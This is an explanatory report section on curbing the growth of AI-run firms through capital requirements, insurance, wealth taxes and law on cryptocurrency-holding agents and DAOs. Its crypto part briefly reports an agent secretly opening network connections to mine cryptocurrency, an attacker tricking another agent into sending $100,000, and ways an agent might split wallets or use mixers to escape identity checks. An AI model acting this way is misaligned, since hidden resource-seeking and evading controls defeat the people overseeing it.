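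Ethereum's penalty works because a computer can prove that somebody signed two conflicting records. It is harder for a computer to prove that an agent sold a customer bad coffee, so a person or another AI would have to judge the dispute. A stake in a system's own token is also weak security, because a scandal could destroy the token's value just when victims needed the money.

A deposit slows growth if it rises with the firm's wealth. If the agent in the worked example had to keep 20% of its wealth in a deposit earning 4%, its growth would fall from 20% to about 17% a year, and the agent would hold half of all wealth after 34 years instead of 28. A fixed deposit of $5 million could prevent a start-up from entering the market but would have little effect on a firm with $1 billion.

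### How insurance changes behaviour

Compulsory insurance can give a small firm a reason to be careful even if it has little capital. If the delivery firm had to insure against the full $10 million loss, a fair premium would be $1 million a year without the safety system and $0.1 million with it. Spending $0.5 million on the system would then save the firm $0.9 million in premiums. The firm would rarely buy this cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

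This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has the safety system. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm gains nothing by being careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A firm with $6 million that would have bought the system if uninsured would then go without it. Shavell concluded that requiring minimum assets may work better than requiring insurance in such cases.

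*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ways insurers reduce moral hazard. They leave part of each loss with the client, charge riskier clients more, monitor them, and refuse claims from those who break the policy's terms. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, car insurers offer devices that record how people drive and have invested in research on better headlights. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor similarly plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk.

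Insurers can also close a business by refusing to cover it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil in 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying it. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. If banks and landlords demanded proof of insurance from every AI-run firm, an insurer's refusal could have a similar effect.

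Insurers refuse clients who are likely to make expensive claims, but a firm can be very large without being dangerous. A careful AI-run firm would pay low premiums and could reinvest the savings.

The record of cyber insurance is also discouraging. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, imposed shallow security requirements and often reimbursed ransoms. Trout argues that insurance does more to reduce harm when accidents are catastrophic and hurt people who are not the firm's customers. Unlike customers, bystanders cannot protect themselves by avoiding a firm with a bad record.

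### Insurers retreat from AI

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm from it even if the insurer has not charged for the risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that such "silent" cover makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* also reports that some in the industry think these warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

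Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policies, published optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms from advertising. It defines generative AI as any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). CSIS reports that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. That July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

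An insurance marketplace counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These records are regulatory filings, so they do not show how many customers have lost cover. An insurance lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected wider use to follow the filings, but said insurers were still weighing their options.

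The exclusions could leave an AI-run firm with almost no liability cover. Rosanes describes a builder who, after using AI for one estimate, could lose cover for a later claim connected with it. In an AI-run shop, AI sets the cleaning rota, chooses the stock and hires the staff. If a customer slipped on a wet floor, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the AI's decisions.

Specialist cover exists but is limited. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some losses were now explicitly insured, while others were excluded or fell under silent cover, where a policy neither names nor excludes them. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, although Semafor notes that the figure is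 disputed. By comparison, Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion.

Limits on the cover insurers offer could make compulsory insurance an accidental cap on firm size. Suppose a law required every AI-run firm to have liability cover worth 10% of its assets. If insurers offered no more than $50 million per client, no firm could hold more than $500 million in assets. The cap would rise whenever insurers became more confident and offered more cover, and nobody would have set it with the distribution of wealth in mind.

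A large firm could also avoid the ceiling by using a captive, an insurance company that it owns and funds. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A firm with a captive has no outside insurer to satisfy, but small firms can rarely afford to set up a captive. Exclusions might therefore help the largest AI-run firms by driving out smaller competitors. Trout would bar captives that cover only their owner.

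### Can insurers price rare, correlated losses?

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects about 100 losses, or $100 million, so a fair premium is $10,000 per firm. The number of losses will almost never exceed 130, so a reserve of $30 million is enough. If investors want 8% a year on that reserve, each firm pays about $240 extra.

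If all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that one defect hits them all, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the loss in a bad year is $10 billion. Paying 8% on a reserve of that size costs $800 million a year, which raises the premium from about $10,000 to $90,000 per firm. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of an AI agent may make correlated errors within and between firms. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading likely played a role and which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of share value.

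Insurers also have little data from which to estimate the chance of a disaster. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability of three years without a disaster would be 97%, and if it were 10%, the probability would still be 73%. Three years without a disaster therefore barely help an insurer choose between two premiums that differ tenfold. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, finds that generative AI strains the usual tests of insurability most in three areas: the largest possible loss, the average loss and insurers' knowledge of how clients use it. CSIS reports that false content from AI has led to losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

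Insurers can therefore price ordinary accidents at separate firms, but their price for a defect shared by thousands of firms would be largely a guess. This is a particular problem for AI-run firms, because a human-run firm can at least override a faulty model while the developer repairs it.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident at any price that power companies could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, for total coverage of roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that total unless Congress decides otherwise.

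Sharing the bill for an accident gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. But Congress passed the act to help the nuclear industry grow, and limiting liability lowered the operators' costs. A similar act for AI could also lower operators' costs and help the industry grow.

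AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like that required of nuclear operators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) agrees that private insurers cannot absorb the largest losses alone, but doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while an AI model may run inside millions of business processes. Officials would have to establish that thousands of scattered losses had one cause. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses. It also wants licensed outside inspectors and a national database of AI incidents, so that insurers know more about what they are covering.

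Trout, who works for AIUC, wants to require insurance only for catastrophic harm from a few major AI developers. The cover would come from a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its clients). This would partly solve the problem of correlated losses, because it would insure the developer whose model causes them. It would do little to limit the growth of an AI-run grocer that rents the model, causes no catastrophe and reinvests all its profits.

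### Who would set the amount?

Several proposals would require AI-run firms to have money at stake, but they do not specify the most important number, the amount required. Hadfield and Koh argue that if AI agents became legal persons, they would need assets in their own name that a court could seize, but do not say how much. Delaware's draft would have the Secretary of State set the minimum capital, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue for the plan without naming a figure. If the minimum were $1 million, a business like the delivery firm would meet it and still not buy the safety system.

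Competition for registration fees also encourages states to keep minimum capital requirements low. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states had mostly stopped requiring any starting capital for ordinary companies. Kentucky, for example, had repealed a minimum of $1,000. A national regulator would be under less pressure to attract registrations but would still have to estimate the harm each business could do. Insurers have more practice at this and lose money when they guess too low. However, the history of cyber insurance suggests that they may compete for clients by asking too few questions.

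A combination of capital requirements and insurance would probably work best. A regulator could set a minimum amount for each type of business, based on the worst accident it could plausibly cause, and let firms meet it with their own funds or with insurance from a company they did not own. The regulator would have to count linked firms together and check the amount regularly, because owners can withdraw money after a company has registered.

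Capital requirements, bonds and compulsory insurance all base the amount required on the harm a firm could cause, which may have little to do with its size. Suppose the worst accident an online bookshop could cause would do $1 million of damage. Capital of $1 million would be enough to pay for it in full, whether the shop owned $2 million or $2 billion. To slow the shop's growth, lawmakers would have to require far more money than its victims could ever need, and its owners could fairly call that a tax.

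## Could a progressive tax on AI-held wealth slow its growth?

A wealth tax takes a percentage of what each payer owns, minus debts, every year. In the worked example, the agent's wealth grows at 20% a year and everyone else's grows at 2%. A 15% tax at the end of each year would leave the agent with 1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02 times what it had at the start, so it would grow at the same rate as everyone else and its share of wealth would stay at 1%. At a lower tax rate, its share would still rise, but more slowly than without the tax.

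| Yearly tax on the agent's wealth | Its growth after tax | Years to half of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28 |
| 2% | 17.6% | 32 |
| 5% | 14% | 41 |
| 10% | 8% | 80 |
| 15% | 2% | Never |

These figures assume that only the agent pays the tax and that the government spends the revenue. If everyone paid the same rate, the tax would slow everyone equally, and the agent would still reach half in 28 years.

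A lower rate is enough if the government saves the revenue. Suppose the agent and everyone else each hold $100 billion, and the tax is 7.5%. The agent's wealth grows to $120 billion and it pays $9 billion in tax, which leaves $111 billion. Everyone else's wealth grows to $102 billion, and a public fund adds the $9 billion, which also makes $111 billion. The agent can therefore never hold more than half of the total wealth, provided the fund grows as fast as other people's wealth.

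### Stopping growth at a chosen size

A 15% annual tax on every firm's wealth would be ruinous, because a firm that earned 5% a year would shrink by about 11% a year. A progressive tax avoids this by charging a higher rate on wealth above a threshold.

Suppose firms pay no wealth tax on their first $10 billion and 50% a year on anything above it. A firm with $12.5 billion that earns 20% has $15 billion at the end of the year. It pays half of the $5 billion above the threshold and is back at $12.5 billion. Growth would stop at $25 billion with a top rate of 25%, and at $50 billion with a top rate of 20%. It would never stop with a top rate below about 16.7%.

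The right tax rate depends on how fast the agent's wealth grows. If it earned 30% a year, a top rate of 20% would never stop its growth, while a rate of 50% would stop it at about $14 billion. A government unsure of what future agents will earn should therefore set a high top rate. It would also need an aggregation rule, so that an enterprise could not split into ten parts and claim the $10 billion allowance for each.

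A progressive tax on AI-held wealth works much like a size cap, but a firm that crosses the threshold owes tax instead of breaking the law. Even if lawmakers set the threshold too low, an unusually productive firm can still grow a little beyond it.

### Why taxes on profit do less

The American corporate tax takes 21% of profit. If the agent paid that on everything it earned, its growth would fall to 15.8%, and it would reach half of all wealth in 36 years. The tax would have to take 90% of the agent's profit to hold its growth to 2%.

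Most growing firms pay less than the full tax rate. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) explains that firms can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment. These deductions roughly exempt the normal return, which is the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile.

For example, a firm might earn $20 million and spend it all on robots. American law now lets firms deduct the full cost of most equipment at once, so this firm's taxable profit would be zero. It would owe tax later, when the robots earned money, unless it spent that money on more robots. A firm that reinvests everything in equipment can postpone the tax for as long as it keeps growing.

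Profit taxes also usually exclude unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of things a firm has not sold. If a firm bought $100 million of land that gained 20% a year, and paid 21% of the gain in tax every year, it would have $6.1 billion after 28 years. If it paid the tax only when it sold the land at the end, it would have $13 billion.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares wealth taxes with income taxes in a computer model. The model measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything. Wealth taxes cut the coefficient from about 0.63 to 0.15, while income taxes that funded a universal basic income left it almost unchanged. The model allows for some avoidance and flight abroad, but it values firms at book value, the figure in their accounts, so its tax office never has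 to work out what a firm is really worth.

### The American tax on hoarded profit

The United States already has a tax meant to make companies pay out their profits. The accumulated earnings tax takes 20% of the profit that a company keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business, if the company keeps it to spare shareholders the tax on dividends. The Tax Adviser suggests that officials may now take more interest in this tax, because Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, which made it more attractive to leave profits in a company.

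If this tax applied to everything the agent kept, on top of the ordinary corporate tax, the agent's growth would fall to 12.6%, and it would need 46 years to reach half. But the tax would rarely apply. *Sec. 1.537-1 Reasonable needs of the business* (Tax Notes) covers a company's reasonably anticipated needs as well as its present ones, so a grocer saving for ten new shops can keep the money without owing this tax. If the grocer never opens them, officials can consider that when they judge its later savings. An agent that reinvests everything spends its earnings on the business, so it has no idle cash to tax.

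Officials also have to pursue the tax case by case. According to PolicyRisk, it exempts the first $250,000 of most companies' accumulated profits, and a company owes nothing until the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) raises it in an audit. According to an IRS document, the tax counts as a penalty, so its terms are read strictly. A company without shareholders might escape the tax entirely, because it would have nobody to spare from dividend tax.

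Lawmakers could drop the test of reasonable needs and require large firms to pay money out. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, suggest a minimum spending rule for rich individuals. American foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets a year. Requiring an AI-run firm to pay out 5% of its wealth would slow its growth as much as a 5% tax would, but its owners would receive the money and could invest it in another AI-run firm.

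### How much should people take from an AI that owns everything?

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for different stages of automation. While people still account for most consumption, they would mainly tax consumption, because taxing the normal return on capital discourages investment. A tax on human consumption stops working if AI systems come to absorb most resources for their own purposes, because there is then little human consumption to tax.

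Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which one AI entity owns all capital. It spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest after tax, while people live on the tax revenue. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare the choice to harvesting a growing tree.

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place today on a unit of wellbeing next year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. This rate doesn't depend on the speed of growth, because two effects cancel. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer in the future, when they will need the money less. If people are less willing to trade consumption this year for consumption later, and capital earns 20%, the best rate rises to about 11%.

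Because this tax falls on the AI's whole capital, it is comparable to the wealth tax in the table. At 4% the agent would own half of all wealth in 38 years, and at 11% in about 100. Both rates are below 15% because the government in the model wants the AI's capital to keep growing, as long as people share in the proceeds. The model's government also sees no harm in an AI owning everything, and it can always collect the tax. Concern about the power that comes with wealth is a reason to set a higher rate, and to do so before the AI owns everything.

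### What happened to real wealth taxes

Twelve European countries taxed individuals' wealth in 1990, but only Norway, Spain and Switzerland still do, according to the Scottish Government's evidence review *Wealth taxation in Scotland*. Norway and the Swiss canton with the highest rate charge about 1%, and Spain's top rate is 3.5%. The Swiss tax raises more than 1% of national income, Norway's raises 0.4% and Spain's raises 0.04%. *Wealth taxes and high-net-worth individuals in Europe* (Varaschin, Parrinello and Zucman, 2025) attributes most of the repeals to concerns about inefficiency and low revenue.

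Even a one-time wealth tax can be hard to pass. In November 2026, Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires by 52.8% to 47.2%, after opponents spent $378 million (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). They also approved a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). Neither voters nor economists have experience with anything close to a 15% annual tax.

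Valuation is a serious problem for a tax on AI-run firms. Norway values shares in unlisted companies at book value, which is often half of their market value or less, according to *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026). At half of market value, a 15% tax would amount to a 7.5% tax, and the agent would own half of all wealth in 54 years. The discount could be larger for an AI-run firm whose main asset is software it developed itself.

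Exemptions also let wealth escape the tax. After Spain exempted some family businesses in 1994, the share of assets that qualified rose from 21% to 70%, the Scottish review reports. In Catalonia, a tax increase of 0.1 percentage points reduced taxable wealth by 3.24% over four years because people moved their wealth into forms the tax did not reach, not because they saved less. A government loses some revenue this way, but it may fail entirely to slow an agent, because wealth that escapes the tax keeps growing at the full rate.

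Estimates of how strongly people respond to a wealth tax differ by a factor of 800, according to *Behavioural responses to a wealth tax* (Advani and Tarrant). Much of the difference depends on who reports the wealth. Swiss taxpayers declare their own financial assets, and a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the tax rate raised declared wealth by 4.3% after five years. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites a breakdown that attributes 55% of the Swiss response to evasion or avoidance, 24% to migration and 21% to higher house prices. In Norway, banks and employers report much of the information directly, and researchers have found little under-reporting. Banks could also report an AI-run firm's cash and listed shares, but not its software.

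Some rich people emigrate when wealth taxes rise. *Taxing top wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2026) used Scandinavian records and found that one extra percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) found a sharper response when Norway raised its top rate. The share of affected households that emigrated rose from 0.2% to more than 2% in the year of the reform. Two-fifths of the households that left owned firms, and those firms' revenue fell by 12.6% compared with firms whose owners stayed. An AI-run firm would probably be harmed less by its owner's departure, because the owner was not running it. The firm itself could also move more easily than a family with children at school.

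### Should the firm, its owner or its computing power pay?

The surviving European wealth taxes fall on people, but they can still slow a firm's growth because its owners may need its cash to pay them. Norway's tax led private firms to pay higher dividends and invest less, but had little effect on listed firms, whose owners can sell some shares. Argentina's bill would allow companies with no shareholders, which would leave no owner to tax.

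Governments could tax an AI-run company's wealth directly. Luxembourg stopped taxing individuals' wealth in 2006 but still taxes corporate wealth. Korinek and Lockwood point out that corporate income tax already applies to non-human legal entities, so tax offices would have an existing system to build on.

A progressive tax on firms treats owners unfairly. A million people with small pensions invested in one giant firm would pay the top rate, while a billionaire with stakes in a hundred medium-sized firms might pay nothing. One solution is to tax the firm and refund shareholders whose own wealth is below the threshold. The firm would still grow more slowly, because the refund would go to its shareholders. A firm without shareholders would get no refund. The government would also need a separate tax on billionaires' combined holdings.

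Firms could also pay the tax in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would make the public part-owner of generative AI companies. If private owners handed over 2% of their remaining shares each year, the public would own 43% of the firm after 28 years. Nobody would have to value the firm or sell its assets. The firm would grow as fast as before, but the public would receive more of its dividends and have more votes on whether to pay them.

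Governments could instead tax computing power. Several American proposals in 2026 would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Wossnig reports Dave Friedman's objections, including that developers decide what counts as a token and could redesign their systems to use fewer. The price per token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token that was initially 1% of the price would be twice the price a year later. A tax on computing power would also have the main weakness of a cap, since a rich firm may use very little computing power.

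### Would the tax slow useful investment?

Trammell and Patel expect taxes on capital to matter much more once machines can do all work. Equipment such as a hammer has little value without a worker to use it, so when the rich bought more equipment in the past, returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and eventually to those who saved the most and invested for the long run. They have mainly human heirs in mind, but an AI agent that reinvests everything fits this description even better.

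They conclude that a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They also accept that the tax would permanently slow growth, because it would reduce saving in an economy that grows by accumulating capital.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. For capital's share of income to approach 100% while workers still earn something, new machines must always return enough to cover their depreciation and compensate savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to return 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

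Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, then under a 50% tax on capital income they will fund only projects that earn at least 8%. Nobody builds the factory that would have earned 6%, so workers have less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop investors from escaping it by moving their money abroad, but they could still spend the money instead of saving it. A country acting alone would do worse because its investors could also move their money to countries without the tax. Governments have agreed on a minimum corporate tax but not on a wealth tax.

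This objection is weaker for the agents the tax targets. Albrecht's savers stop investing because they would rather spend, but an agent with an open-ended goal has little reason to spend instead of invest. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the AI reinvests the same share of its pre-tax output whatever the tax rate. A $10 billion threshold would also spare new firms, although the tax could still deter some investors who fund start-ups in the hope of owning a very large company.

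The tax would still reduce output if the agent really were better at using money. Moving $1 billion from an agent earning 20% to people earning 2% would lower output by $180 million a year. As with a size cap, the loss would be smaller if other firms could rent an equally good agent.

Korinek and Lockwood would limit the damage by putting the heaviest taxes on rents, meaning returns above the level needed to make an investment worthwhile. If that level were 5% a year, a tax that took everything above it would cut the agent's growth from 20% to 5%, and the agent would need 159 years to reach half of all wealth. But tax officials would have to distinguish rents from rewards for risk-taking or years of earlier research. They could avoid that problem, and most of the lost output, by taking the tax in shares and leaving the money in the firm. The agent would then keep growing at 20%, and the public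 would have to control it through its shareholder votes.

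## Can the law reach AI agents funded by cryptocurrency?

Officials can collect a tax more easily from a firm with a bank account, because they can order the bank to pay. Cryptocurrency is digital money that its owner can hold and send without a bank. If an AI agent kept its savings in cryptocurrency, a court could dissolve the agent's company without gaining control of the money. But courts can act against the people and businesses the agent deals with, and the best-known agents with funds have all depended on people.

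### How software can hold money

A blockchain is a public record of payments that many independent computers maintain jointly. As the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a user keeps coins in a wallet, which has a public address, like an account number, and a private key, like a password. Anyone with the key can spend the coins.

A key is only a long number, so a program can store and use one. An AI agent can pay $500 for computing power by signing the order with its key and adding a small fee. The network records the payment without checking anyone's identity. The agent can also create any number of wallets for free, which makes splitting its money much cheaper than splitting a company.

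A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but cryptocurrency payments are normally final, and this can hurt the agent too. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

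Two other inventions make cryptocurrency more useful to a business. A stablecoin is a token designed to stay worth one dollar, usually because its issuer holds a dollar in reserve for each token. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. For example, an agent could put $10,000 into a contract that pays a programmer for code once it passes a test. The programmer does not have to trust the agent, or even know that it is an AI. Marino and Juels fear that an agent could hire criminals in the same way.

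### Agents that already have funds

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. It received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT and, by promoting the coin, raised the wallet's value to over $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. People were involved at every stage. Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, created the chatbot, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a stranger created GOAT. The gain was a windfall from speculators who found the joke funny, not the return of a business that could earn 20% every year.

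An agent may also try to get cryptocurrency without being asked. Marino and Juels report that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found an agent opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to earn coins by doing computing work for a blockchain.

In May 2026 a project called ClawBank announced that its agent, Manfred, had formed a company by itself. JBizNews identifies the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. According to BlockEden's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred also obtained a tax number, an insured bank account and a wallet, and was due to start trading cryptocurrency by the end of the month.

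The evidence for this is weak. The reports repeat ClawBank's account, and BlockEden sells services to blockchain businesses. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports that Justice Conder, the developer, claimed only that Manfred was the first "to the company's knowledge". BlockEden itself points out that the tax form requires a human "responsible party" and that banks must identify a business's owners, so either a person was responsible for the company or somebody gave the authorities false information. The blog Rentier Digital says that Conder filled in a form.

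Whoever did the paperwork, ClawBank evidently needed more than a wallet, because it also sought a company, a tax number and a bank account. Other firms now sell these steps as a product. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announces a service that lets a customer's agent form an LLC and open a bank account for it in one conversation. Each agent can have its own LLC, account and card. This would make it easier to split an enterprise into many firms, but a bank that checked its customers properly would still have a human name for each firm.

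### Organisations that vote by token

DAOs, the code-run groups that Argentina's bill would recognise as companies, usually issue tokens that carry votes. Lido, one of the largest, pools its users' Ether and stakes it for a reward. Token holders choose who does the staking. According to a court's summary of the allegations against it, Lido stakes more than $30 billion at a time and earns about $50 million a year in fees. An AI agent could vote in a DAO as easily as a person, since voting requires only a wallet.

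A DAO that registers nowhere gives its members no limited liability, so some governments offer DAOs a legal form. Since 2021, Wyoming has let them register as a special kind of LLC. The DAO's smart contracts must be updatable, and it dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. In 2024, Wyoming added a nonprofit form that requires at least 100 members.

The Marshall Islands has offered its own type of company for DAOs since 2022, and asks members with at least 25% of the votes to prove who they are. An agent could stay below that threshold by spreading its tokens over several wallets, unless somebody noticed that it controlled them all.

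BlockEden reports that few DAOs have used the legal form Wyoming created for them, because somebody still has to sign bank documents and answer for the organisation if it is sued. An AI-run DAO would have the same problem.

### From Ooki to Lido

The first important case concerned a trading platform that let customers bet on cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders ran it through an ordinary company, bZeroX, and then handed it to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later called Ooki. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, sued the DAO in 2022. The CFTC (2023) said the founders had set up the DAO "with an evasive purpose".

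Ooki DAO did not defend itself, and in June 2023 the judge ruled against it by default. The law in question applies to any "person", which includes associations. Fintech and Digital Assets' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) explains that the court held the DAO to be an unincorporated association under California law. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the companies that hosted the DAO's website and registered its address to take the site down. In a related order, the CFTC had found the founders liable, as members, for the DAO's debts.

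An organisation therefore cannot escape a regulator just by registering nowhere. But a default judgment is a weak precedent, because nobody argued the DAO's side at the end. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, had refused to support the action, saying it raised novel and complex questions. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* adds that the money may be hard to collect because tokens are difficult to connect with real people. Hosting companies are much easier to find than token holders.

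Private plaintiffs have relied on partnership law instead. In March 2023 a California court allowed users who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack to sue members of the bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor, as partners. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the ruling as purportedly the first to examine a DAO's status under state law.

A larger case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), followed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Andrew Samuels, who had bought about 132 Lido tokens and sold them at a loss, claimed that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities and that four investment firms were liable as its partners. A company arguing on Lido's behalf replied that nobody could sue Lido because it was just autonomous software.

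Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the complaint described "an entity run by people", with votes, a treasury and more than 70 employees. In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they do not mean to. Each partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts. Three of the investors had allegedly taken part in running Lido, so the claims against them could proceed. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens. He decided only that Samuels had alleged enough for the case to continue.

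If an AI agent held all of a DAO's tokens and made every decision, there would be no partnership, because a partnership needs at least two persons and the law does not treat an AI as a person. If people held the tokens but let the agent decide everything, they could argue that they were as passive as Robot Ventures. That argument might fail, because the judge left open whether a partnership might include every token holder.

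This uncertainty gives investors a reason to register their DAO. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the risk of unlimited liability would deter token buyers and recommends forming a proper legal entity. An agent that needs human investors would face the same pressure, but one that already has enough money would not.

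### Code that nobody owns

Eight days after the Lido ruling, the Fifth Circuit decided a case about Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that make payments hard to trace. Many users each put, say, 100 Ether into a common pool and receive a password, which they later use to withdraw the same amount into a new wallet. Outsiders can see every deposit and withdrawal but cannot easily match them. North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money, so in 2022 the US Treasury prohibited dealings with it.

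The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and nobody could own the pool contracts. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers had permanently given up the power to change them. After that, nobody could alter the contracts, remove them or stop anyone from using them.

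The ruling interprets only one law, which Congress could amend, and it covers the code, not the coins that pass through it. The court also accepted that people can control some contracts, which Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) describes as those that their operators can update or disconnect. Because Wyoming requires a DAO's contracts to be updatable, officials have someone to give orders to.

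The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, the Treasury said it had used its discretion and did not say that the Fifth Circuit's ruling required the removal.

According to the DeFi Education Fund, the Treasury had earlier argued that it was still unsettled whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" and whether its changeable contracts were property.

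The practical lesson matters more for an AI agent than the legal one. The pool contracts kept working throughout the sanctions, so an order against the code would not have changed anything by itself. The sanctions worked by frightening people away from using the pools.

Prosecutors have had more success against people. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions, according to Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a similar service called Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. If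 an agent wrote and released a smart contract like Tornado Cash's on its own, prosecutors would have to look for the person who deployed the agent.

### Where the law still has a grip

Companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them by using the coin's smart contract to block an address, which stops its owner from moving the coins. Marino and Juels suggest that issuers could also require proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint on a phone, before an unusual payment goes through. An agent could avoid freezing by holding Ether instead, but Ether lost about two-thirds of its value in 2022, so a shop that kept its working capital in Ether that year would have struggled to pay its suppliers.

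Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can refuse a customer or block an account. So can companies that keep customers' keys. Most large exchanges also check identities. Marino and Juels warn that an agent could choose exchanges with lax checks, or use a service like Tornado Cash to hide where its coins came from. Still, the blockchain keeps a permanent record of payments, and once investigators connect one address with a person or firm, they can often trace others.

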